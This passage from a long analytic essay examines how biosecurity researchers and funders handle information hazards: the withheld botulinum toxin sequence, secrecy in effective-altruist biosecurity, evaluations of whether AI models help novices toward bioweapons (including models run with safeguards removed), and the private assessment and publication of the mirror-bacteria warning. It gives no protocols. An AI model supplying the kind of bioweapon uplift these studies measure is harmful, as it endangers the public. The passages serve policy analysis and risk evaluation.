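Keim, a former chair of the national biosecurity board, praised the California team for noticing the danger and thought the journal had found an effective compromise by publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared, and could have received the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. He pointed out that hospitals and banks protect sensitive information every day.

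Keim also worried that scientists might use security as an excuse to hold back their competitors. He suggested having a neutral third party control access to the data, or setting a fixed date for its release. Either measure would have helped in this case. Arnon's fears may well have been sincere, but a researcher who discovers something important also benefits from being the only one able to study it.

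### Gaps in the existing rules

Arnon and the journal had little official guidance. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that a 1985 US directive let the government either classify fundamental research or leave scientists free to publish it, with no option in between. Classifying the bird flu papers would have been impractical because the researchers had worked in unclassified laboratories. The US government could not simply order a journal to remove a dangerous passage, though it might have been able to use export controls, as the Dutch government tried to do with Fouchier's research. The toxin sequence stayed out of the journal only because the authors volunteered to omit it.

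In practice, journal editors usually decided whether to publish, and they nearly always did (*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*). One of them, Arturo Casadevall, told NPR that editors were handling such papers case by case and lacked the expertise to do it well. He and several other editors wanted a national board to assess papers for security risks. But he said nobody had worked out how to get restricted findings to the scientists who needed them.

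Lewis and colleagues argue that the rules define dangerous research too narrowly. US policy on "dual-use" research, which can serve good or harmful purposes, applied only to projects that involved an organism or toxin on an official list and fell into one of seven categories of worrying experiment. With clear limits like these, scientists know what they must do, but research outside the limits can still produce dangerous information. For example, an apparently harmless study of how a common drug works might help someone make a germ that resists it.

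Another problem is that scientists have incentives to share their work. Funders increasingly require them to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for work they withhold. Researchers at MIRI, by contrast, had more reason to keep their work private.

### Assessing the hazard earlier

The paper first proposes that scientists try to predict dangerous results before starting an experiment, when they can still change the design or agree on who will see the results. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses initial trials of a similar idea, early-stage peer review, in which other scientists examine a project near its beginning.

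This would have suited the bird flu experiments, whose purpose was to test whether the virus could spread between mammals. It might also have helped with mousepox, if the result was as predictable as the second Australian group claimed. But it would not have helped Arnon, who found the toxin while investigating a sick baby. His department said it did not typically discover agents that might be new or important to national security. Discoveries like this need a standing procedure that specifies whom to contact and which laboratories should receive samples.

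Lewis and colleagues then suggest several questions for judging how dangerous a piece of information is:

- How much does it add to what is already widely available?
- If an attacker would need several pieces of information, is this the hardest one to find, and how many others are still missing?
- Could it make up for something else the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment?
- Will it become more dangerous as technology gets cheaper?

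Whether defenders should share an idea widely depends partly on who the attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers probably know the easy ideas already, so defenders can share those widely. But if there are many unskilled attackers, the lack of even an easy idea may stop most of them. Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson addressed this question in a 2020 paper that compared the threat from amateur biologists, disgruntled researchers and governments.

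Lewis and colleagues also give two historical examples of what Bostrom called attention hazards. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and developed its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program. These examples are stronger than most in the debate because Japan and al-Qaeda went on to act.

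When researchers are unsure how dangerous something is, the paper advises caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it. Arnon's team followed much the same principle, with poor results. But the paper adds that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. For the toxin, this would have meant keeping the sequence out of print and sending the strain to the CDC at once.

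The last proposal is to disclose information in the way that most favors defenders over attackers. Journals could verify who is reading a sensitive result. Authors could avoid pointing out how someone might misuse their findings, or rely on technical language and on the practical skills that papers seldom explain. The paper concedes that such barriers have drawbacks and may weaken as science becomes easier for outsiders to follow.

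These proposals improve on a simple choice between openness and secrecy, but they leave much to judgment. The paper offers no way to score the answers and little guidance on who should decide, which was the main weakness in the toxin case. A team could answer every question conscientiously and still be wrong about a fact, as Arnon's was about the antitoxin, and it would need someone outside the team to find the error.

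FHI's biologists also worked on protections that don't depend on secrecy. Gregory Lewis, the paper's lead author, and several colleagues studied how investigators might trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

### How the institute handled its own work

According to Sandberg, FHI advised other organizations on their information hazard policies and on particular hazards. In his history of the institute, he does not describe any procedure FHI had for reviewing its own sensitive research, or say whether FHI ever withheld a paper. He warned that the history was incomplete, so FHI may have had rules he didn't mention.

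Elaborate rules would not have suited the institute, however. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Bostrom looked for people willing to work in areas without a clear methodology. Sandberg recalls that the institute put little emphasis on structure, process and hierarchy, and that most meetings were for discussing ideas, often informally. As it grew, staff could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy. A need-to-know rule would have been hard to enforce in offices where researchers constantly started conversations and visitors were almost always working in the main meeting rooms.

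This arrangement makes it easy to ask a colleague, who might well be an expert on information hazards, for an opinion before publishing. It also leaves few records and depends on the researcher realizing that there is something to ask about. Sandberg thought the institute had "somewhat failed" to replace its early informality with a better structure as it expanded. He was writing about management in general, but a group of 40 people with a biosafety team needed a written procedure more than the handful who started it did.

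## Biosecurity claims whose threat models were kept private

Stephen Arnon withheld the sequence of the botulinum toxin he had found, but he publicly described the discovery and why it worried him. Groups that try to prevent engineered pandemics sometimes withhold more, asking donors for money or governments for laws without fully describing their threat model. A threat model is a specific account of who could cause a catastrophe, by what means and how likely it is. The people who would pay for the project or obey the law then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the full argument for it.

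Many of the threat models behind effective altruist work on pandemics remain private. The threat models behind early claims that AI could help people make biological weapons were also kept private. Researchers have since begun to test those claims.

### Complaints from inside the field

The 2023 forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, also titled *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, described the problem from an insider's perspective. The author accepted that the dangers were real and did not ask for less caution. The author disclosed a biosecurity scholarship from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) as a possible conflict of interest.

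According to the post, Open Philanthropy essentially controlled entry to all effective altruist community-building in biosecurity. Its staff were more cautious about information hazards than even other experts, and were too busy for newcomers to learn their reasoning in conversation, let alone criticize it. In a survey of effective altruists mentioned in Nonlinear's digest, a few people similarly complained that certain groups were far more cautious than experts thought necessary.

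The author argued that this led junior people to defer to their seniors' conclusions without fully understanding the reasons. It also narrowed the range of projects. A biosecurity researcher who read a draft described a "gospel" of approved interventions that took up most of newcomers' attention. People kept asking if the researcher planned to work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can kill germs in indoor air. The researcher thought many other defenses deserved attention and sensed that even experienced colleagues were reluctant to look for them.

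One commenter on the post had chosen to work on ultraviolet light partly because it has little potential for misuse, so they didn't have to keep track of what was safe to say. They admitted that working on a riskier technology might have done more good. They also pointed out that junior people who do secret work have little to show a future employer.

Another complaint was that nobody could compare priorities, because judging whether engineered pandemics are more dangerous than AI requires concrete threat models, which may themselves be hazardous. The published estimates differ too widely to help much. A commenter noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pathogens at 3% over a century, while the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours put the risk of an existential biological catastrophe at around 0.1%. In a forecasting tournament, forecasters with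 strong track records thought engineered pathogens were about a seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100, while experts in the relevant fields thought they were nearly twice as likely.

Secrecy is probably not the main reason for these differences, since people also disagree widely about AI risk, which they discuss openly. But when two estimates differ by a factor of thirty, a reader would normally compare the reasoning behind them, and here part of it is missing. A student organizer wrote of having no threat model to show the biologists and engineers in the group, who often dismissed the danger after thinking about it briefly. The organizer could ask them to defer to the field or let them lose interest, and liked neither option.

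The post's most serious complaint was about policy. One of the author's mentors said that advocates who can't disclose their reasoning can't invite outsiders to examine it, and that this secrecy made people suspicious and was already causing a backlash. A professor broadly sympathetic to effective altruism could not understand how its biosecurity specialists expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

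These are anonymous, secondhand reports. When a reader later asked for examples of the backlash, another commenter listed several critical works but classed them as suspicion or criticism. The reader thought one of them, a 2019 article by Filippa Lentzos, mainly disputed Open Philanthropy's focus on unlikely but extreme events. Fuller disclosure might not have changed Lentzos's mind, because people can agree about how likely a disaster is and still disagree about how much to spend on it.

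### What a respirator stockpile would have to prove

The post's main example is a stockpile of powered respirators, which use a fan to draw air through a filter. At a low price of $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost

80 million × $500 = $40 billion,

before storage and management. The respirators last about five years, so keeping the stockpile fresh would cost roughly $8 billion a year. The author argued that advocates could justify this only with a detailed account of the pandemic they feared and of why ordinary protective equipment would fail in it.

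A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing account. Let p be the chance in any year of a pandemic severe enough to require the respirators, and L the loss they would prevent that cheaper masks would not. The stockpile pays for itself if

p × L > $8 billion.

If L is $10 trillion, p has to be above 0.08% a year, or one chance in 1,250. If cheaper masks would prevent nine-tenths of that loss, L falls to $1 trillion and p has to be above 0.8%. An official who knows neither number can't tell whether the stockpile is worth its cost.

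One commenter thought advocates could avoid this problem by giving the least hazardous justification that works. The commenter argued that most pandemic response measures also make sense against natural outbreaks, and that many preventive measures make sense against laboratory accidents. The commenter added that most officials don't multiply probabilities by losses anyway, and that an accident is likelier than an attack. When the post's author asked whether this applied to respirators, the commenter thought the risk of accidents could probably justify developing very good protective equipment, and that natural pandemics could easily justify stockpiling basic equipment.

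This is good advice for basic masks. It is less convincing for a $40 billion purchase, because a finance ministry will want to know why cheaper equipment wouldn't do, and advocates may be keeping the answer private. If they want the respirators mainly because of deliberate attacks but talk only about accidents, they mislead officials, who will size the stockpile for the wrong disaster. If officials find out later, they will have good reason to distrust the next request.

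Advocates could instead describe the pandemic without explaining how anyone would cause it. They could stipulate how contagious the disease is, how many people it kills and how long it spreads before symptoms appear, and then show how different masks would perform. Outsiders could then estimate L, but not p, which depends on who could make such a pathogen and how hard it would be.

### Reasons for silence that have nothing to do with danger

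The main reply from a funder came from the head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors. Open Philanthropy did not reply officially in the discussion. The grantmaker agreed that information hazards were a very hard problem but thought they were only one of many causes of the field's opacity. At Effective Giving, the other causes included the staff time needed to write things up, worry about how openness might affect relationships with future donors, and public relations in general. The grantmaker considered these obstacles real but easier to overcome than information hazards, and expected to be disappointed if the program did not start sharing more of its work.

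The reply was candid, and it resembles what Duncan Sabien later said about MIRI's missing lists of outputs. The field may be keeping quiet about some things only to protect a donor relationship, not the public. Funders could state, for each kind of document they withhold, whether the reason is danger or something else. This would reveal very little, and it would show how much of the secrecy they could end immediately.

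The grantmaker also suggested discussing safer subjects more openly, such as how best to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. This would give newcomers practice criticizing their seniors' arguments, even if the most sensitive threat models stayed private.

### A manual, a hotline and a restricted forum

The author proposed three remedies, the first of which was a manual explaining what people could safely discuss. Chris Bakerlee, who worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, and Tessa Alexanian had already drafted one for reading groups and people entering the field. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a May 2024 version adapted for an online course, advises readers not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, to use well-known historical examples and to consult others before acting. It also recommends working on defenses that would help against many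 threats, since people can do this without thinking much about any particular one.

Bakerlee and Alexanian support their caution with an invented example. Suppose that one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that it will become widely known in ten years if nobody publicizes it sooner. Publicizing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, raising the risk from that design by half. They say this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but it actually makes the total 2.5% larger. If the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, it would rise to 10.25%. That increase is still worth avoiding when so many lives are at stake, but it is much smaller than their wording suggests. The example also assumes that nobody would use the extra ten years to prepare a defense. Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that biological weaknesses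 are often far harder to fix than software flaws, and that knowing about a specific threat may not change what defenders should do.

The most useful part of the guidance may be its list of subjects that seem safe, such as the published mousepox and bird flu experiments. Newcomers can consult it without asking anyone. But the post's author noted that the guidance did not cover blogs, social media, shared documents or conversations with AI systems. Alexanian acknowledged that people she respected disagreed with it for opposite reasons. Some thought so much talk of caution might draw attention to the danger, while others thought it encouraged secrecy and deference. Written guidance can't settle these disagreements, but it lets people see the rules and criticize them.

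The second proposal was a hotline, a trusted person whom newcomers could text to ask whether an idea was hazardous. Bakerlee and Alexanian offer something close to this in their guidance. Readers can contact Bakerlee through a form, anonymously if they wish, or write to Alexanian or to Bakerlee's colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell readers to leave out sensitive details until they have arranged a secure way to talk.

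A hotline would reduce needless worry, and unlike Conjecture's coordinator, the person answering would not have to know everyone's secrets. It would do little to reduce deference, because the caller would get a verdict and perhaps no explanation. An adviser who does not make grants would be a better choice to answer it, since a young researcher may hesitate to tell a possible funder about an idea that could look reckless, and anonymity helps only until the conversation requires details. According to the guidance, only Alexanian is not a grantmaker in the field.

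The author's final proposal was a secure online forum with restricted membership, where people could discuss threat models and get feedback. This is the only proposal that would let newcomers examine the reasoning itself, but it is also the riskiest. By the formula Conjecture used, a forum whose 100 members each have a 99% chance of keeping its secrets would have only a 37% chance of avoiding any leak (0.99^100). Whoever chose the members could also exclude critics. A smaller group of reviewers, including some skeptics from outside effective altruism, could read the most important threat models and publish an opinion on whether they justify the spending. The reviewers might conclude that the whole case for some threats was safe to publish, as scientists did after first assessing mirror life in private.

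### Early claims about AI and biological weapons

Bakerlee and Alexanian's list of safe subjects includes what current AI systems can tell people about well-known biological agents, and the published methods of measuring this. But in 2023 the most influential claims about AI and biology rested on evidence that outsiders could not see, or on experiments that could not establish them.

Anthropic said that year that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could give someone more help in misusing biology than the internet alone could. The effect was probably small at the time, but Anthropic worried that it would become serious within two or three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Congress a similar warning. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top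 concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, the company did not publish the questions, the answers or the size of the effect, and declined to comment further on the experiments.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues described their experiments in more detail. In one, groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested pathogens and gave general advice on how to obtain one. In the other, people who had studied biology asked two versions of an open model, one with its safeguards removed, about a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers had privately made a checklist of the information a person would need, and participants obtained some but not all of it. Neither experiment had a comparison group using only a search engine.

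1a3orn, the LessWrong user who later defended open interpretability research, examined these claims in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn had followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and many people who worked on AI policy had praised it. 1a3orn argued that evidence for restricting such models on biological grounds should meet at least two conditions:

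- The model provides help that people can't easily get elsewhere, for example from the internet or textbooks.
- A lack of that help is a major obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in getting materials or doing the laboratory work, better information makes little difference.

In 1a3orn's judgment, none of the cited work met the first condition. Several citations led back to the student experiment, and Anthropic's statements summarized data that nobody outside the company could inspect. 1a3orn gave these statements some weight but did not think they were a sound basis for a law.

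The post also reported that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit where two of the student experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn thought Open Philanthropy might have sincerely funded research that happened to lack control groups, or might have wanted papers that would support a conclusion it had already reached. The funding alone can't show which is true. The stronger criticism is that the experiments had no comparison group, so they could hardly have found that AI made no difference.

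Several readers thought 1a3orn had overstated the case. The policy paper recommended that developers assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits, but it did not call existing models too dangerous to release. One reader agreed that the experiments were inadequate but expected any model good enough to help cure cancer to be good enough to help a terrorist. The same reader was unsure whether to believe biosecurity specialists who feared billions of deaths, because the public arguments were not very impressive and the better ones were presumably secret. One of the researchers later conceded that, without a search-engine group, their paper did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk, but maintained that its main point was about future models.

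In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies with internet-only comparison groups, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. This was a fair judgment of the models at the time, but they were improving quickly.

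AI companies continued to withhold a great deal of information. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found no published evaluations of biological risk from four of the eight companies they examined. Anthropic had published the most, but its account was still hard to interpret. For one test of planning, Anthropic said a model would pose significant additional risk if people using it scored five times as high as people with only the internet. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't say whether a score could exceed 100%.

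Explaining the scale would not have helped a terrorist. Ho and Berg accepted that companies had good reasons to withhold some details, but thought fear of information hazards was "unlikely to be the full story". They still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because nobody could rule out the danger. A company can reasonably restrict its own product on evidence this weak, but a government needs to show more of its reasoning if it wants to restrict every company's products.

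### SecureBio's private test questions

SecureBio's partial solution is its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well an AI system can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The test has 322 questions, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio publishes a description of the test and scores, but not the full set of questions. It shares the test with the major AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

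Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to select all the true ones and no others. A random guess is right about 6% of the time with four statements (1/2^4) and about 0.1% with ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of them in early 2025, as METR (2026) recounts. Outsiders can therefore see, without learning any of the answers, that a model has outscored most experts.

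Keeping the questions private also keeps the test accurate. Developers can train a model on published questions, sometimes by accident, and people can look up the answers. In a later study that used this test and seven others, some participants found online questions from two publicly released tests, and the researchers had to stop collecting data early for one of them.

Because the questions are private, most outsiders can't check whether they are correct or cover skills that matter for making a weapon. The AI companies can, and they have some reason to look for faults, because a high score may oblige them to add expensive safeguards. Their access is better than no outside check, but independent biologists who doubt the danger would be more convincing reviewers.

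By the end of 2025, all the leading AI companies had cited SecureBio's tests, and participants in a congressional hearing had referred to the virology test throughout. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio acknowledged that it was still unclear how scores relate to real danger. Secrecy has little to do with this problem, because reading all 322 questions on the virology test would not show whether a model with a high score can help a beginner in a laboratory.

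### What the controlled studies found

Researchers have studied this in two ways, by giving beginners written problems and by putting them in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a technical background worked on the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people who could program each usually did one coding task, either with AI or without it. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, found that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times its former level. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

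On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the beginners' scores came from just ten people. On most of the tests, the best AI model scored higher alone than the beginners did with its help. Almost 90% of the participants with AI did not mention any trouble with the models' safeguards, which is worrying, though some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

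Zhang and colleagues recognized that publishing their results might be an attention hazard. They decided to publish because concealing the results would make it harder to prepare, and they left out anything that could serve as instructions. Their study gives policymakers much of what was missing in 2023, including a comparison group and the size of the effect.

Laboratory trials are slower and more expensive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. Participants with AI seemed to do somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

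In the largest trial, run in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represented parts of the process of producing a virus. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

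| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasts came from a separate survey of 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference.

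So few people succeeded, however, that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they are compatible with a modest one or none. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

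An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had considered the risks of publishing and approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative each on the board. It would have been better to leave the funders out of that decision, since the AI companies behind the Forum had an interest in the result. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a more convenient one later.

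Outside researchers have since found that poor laboratory skills were only part of the reason so few people succeeded. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyze the trial that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. The original team had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) completed it, which seemed to confirm that the manual work was the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. The transcripts showed that the AI models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make.

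Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. A skeptic's reading of the same transcripts would also be valuable, because two SecureBio staff had co-written the student experiment that 1a3orn criticized. People with training may already benefit more than beginners. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of such experts using AI.

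## Mirror life: private assessment followed by publication

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff had a reputation for extreme caution about information hazards, but they helped produce an unusually detailed public account of a possible biological catastrophe. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Two of the authors had first discussed the danger privately almost three years earlier.

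### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, because an organism that reversed only some of its molecules would stop working. Somebody would have to build it in a laboratory.

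On its own, a mirror bacterium would behave just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, so the danger comes from its contact with other organisms. Immune systems detect bacteria using molecules that fit the bacteria's own, and mirror-image molecules would fit poorly, much as a left hand does in a right-handed glove. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria could therefore evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might leave them alone. They could probably find food, since some nutrients have no left or right form.

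The authors wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. James Smith, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that mirror bacteria could do this even if they were a small share of the world's bacteria. A person inhales about a million bacteria a day, so if only 1% were mirror bacteria, everyone would inhale 10,000 of them daily. Smith also said a partly working immune system may not be enough protection, citing a rare disorder in which many of the body's detectors for bacteria fail and about 30% of patients die before the age of two. He was less sure about plants, which rely more on physical barriers.

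### How the concern spread in private

The basic worry about mirror life was always public. In 1992, the year chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, a letter in *Science* pointed out that normal life would be unable to attack mirror life, and urged anyone who hoped to build it to consider this first. Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) quotes the letter and a similar warning in *Wired* from 2010. Biologists did not seriously follow up on these warnings, because a whole mirror organism seemed so remote.

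*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day meeting in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Building mirror bacteria became a leading candidate because it might reveal something about the origin of life and lead to new kinds of drugs. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalled that everybody there thought the idea was cool and that no specialist in immunology or infectious disease was present. The foundation later funded early work, as did government agencies in China and Germany.

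The same year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life, which someone on its biosecurity team had suggested looking into. Esvelt had earlier argued in public for safeguards on gene drives, a technique he had pioneered for spreading genetic changes through wild populations. The more he learned about mirror life, the more it worried him, but he wasn't an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022, at a restaurant near Washington, he explained his concern to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would tell him what he had missed.

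Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, and they couldn't either. In late 2023 and early 2024, these conversations became an organized investigation. Relman, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and others presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror life would threaten humanity's existence and asked them to refute it. One of these experts was Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant to explore mirror-life technologies. She became convinced that the danger was real and was embarrassed not to have noticed it herself.

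Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps of an immune response. If the body fails to detect an invader, it may never make enough of the right antibodies. Glass came to share the concern in early 2024, when Relman visited him with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. Glass began to fear that his 20 years of work could be leading toward a catastrophe.

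By mid-2024, Glass and Szostak were leading a working group whose members argued over the wording in a shared document. They also briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, several research funders and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying not to "blindside anybody". In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh recounts a briefing that Glass gave to a committee on security in synthetic biology a few weeks before publication, on condition that nobody repeat it in public.

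This was a much more demanding test than any the AI groups are known to have applied to their secrets. Experts who doubted the danger saw the whole argument, and some had professional reasons to want it to be wrong. Yudkowsky, by contrast, judged Roko's post by himself, and Kwa's team spent most of a year without the outside criticism that would have changed its course.

The test still had a weakness, because people who were already worried chose whom to ask, and an expert who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the article. The authors do not include two prominent skeptics, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, and Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas. The 38 signatures show that the argument could persuade eminent doubters, but they do not show how often it failed to.

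The private phase also meant that most people who might have worked toward mirror cells heard nothing for nearly three years after that first conversation. This probably did little harm, because they were still far from succeeding.

### The role of existential-risk funders

The investigation would probably have started later without Open Philanthropy, which suggested the topic, funded Esvelt and employed Wagstaff. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* lists Wagstaff on a grant for scientist-led discussions of the threat. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, was previously director of research at FHI, according to his Coefficient Giving profile. He has spent at least eight years working on how to prevent biological catastrophes from causing human extinction, according to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy later helped fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues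 Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists co-founded to study and address the risk. Smith directs it.

Most of the authors came from mainstream science, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, which lessens the concern that a funder looking for extinction risks may be too ready to believe it has found one. Several had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves, so they had an incentive to conclude that the risk was small. The mainstream scientists also contributed knowledge of immunology and ecology that Esvelt admitted he lacked. Existential-risk researchers took an old and rather strange idea seriously enough to pay for a proper study, and the other scientists made the result credible.

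### The reasons for publishing

The authors explained at the front of the technical report why they were releasing it. They admitted that it would "inevitably" draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and said that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but gave two reasons for choosing it here.

One reason to publish was that well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Researchers unaware of the danger might even make the bacteria hardier so that they were easier to grow. Secrecy offered no good way to prevent this, because the group would have had to find every laboratory and funder that might pursue the goal, then or decades later, and each quiet warning would have spread the secret further. Secrecy would also have kept scientists from upholding a norm against the work, since they wouldn't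 have known about it.

The other reason was that a terrorist could do very little with the report in the near term. According to the authors, creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. The task will become easier as science advances, but much less so if scientists agree not to develop a few critical components.

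A simple calculation shows how publication could reduce misuse even if it gives some people the idea. Let w be the chance that a capable group wants to make mirror bacteria to cause harm, and t the chance that such a group would find the necessary tools within reach. The risk of misuse is then

w × t.

Suppose publication triples w but persuades scientists not to work on the critical components, which cuts t to a fifth of what it would have been. The risk then falls by 40% (3 × 0.2 = 0.6). If scientists ignore the warning and t stays the same, the risk triples. The authors gave no such figures, and nobody knows the real ones, but their argument depends on t falling by a larger factor than w rises.

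Publication created an attention hazard. Smith says malicious actors are now his main concern, since he doesn't expect any well-meaning scientist to go ahead with mirror life. Anyone who had overlooked the remarks of 1992 and 2010 can now read why distinguished biologists take the danger seriously. An attacker may learn more from their judgment than from the idea itself, which had been in print for 32 years.

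The researchers' explanation doesn't mention holding anything back. They had no equivalent of the botulinum toxin sequence to remove, because no one had made a mirror bacterium or knew how to. They did name the components they wanted governments to control. This shows an attacker what to look for, but suppliers and regulators need the same information to know which materials to watch.

### Criticism of the risk estimate

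After the article was published, scientists who had not taken part could criticize it. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington said he expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones and doubted the value of raising the alarm so early. He later told Ornes that mirror life was at about "position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race, although he wanted the discussion to continue. Zhu said mirror organisms were far beyond present-day science. He and others thought it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that might have medical benefits.

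The doubts about timing are mainly a reason to restrict less research now. They don't contradict the article, since its authors also thought the capability was at least a decade away. Ellington's point about competition challenges the article more directly. Its authors had acknowledged that mirror bacteria would be worse at using some nutrients, but thought that freedom from viruses and predators might make up for it. Neither side can be confident about how these effects would balance in a real ecosystem.

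A more specific objection concerns glycans, carbohydrates that already exist in both left- and right-handed forms. Some pathogens contain both forms, and the immune system can recognize both. This is evidence that a mirror bacterium wouldn't be completely invisible to the immune system, but it doesn't show that the body could clear an infection. As Smith pointed out when discussing antibodies, the parts of the immune system depend on one another and often need more than one signal before they respond.

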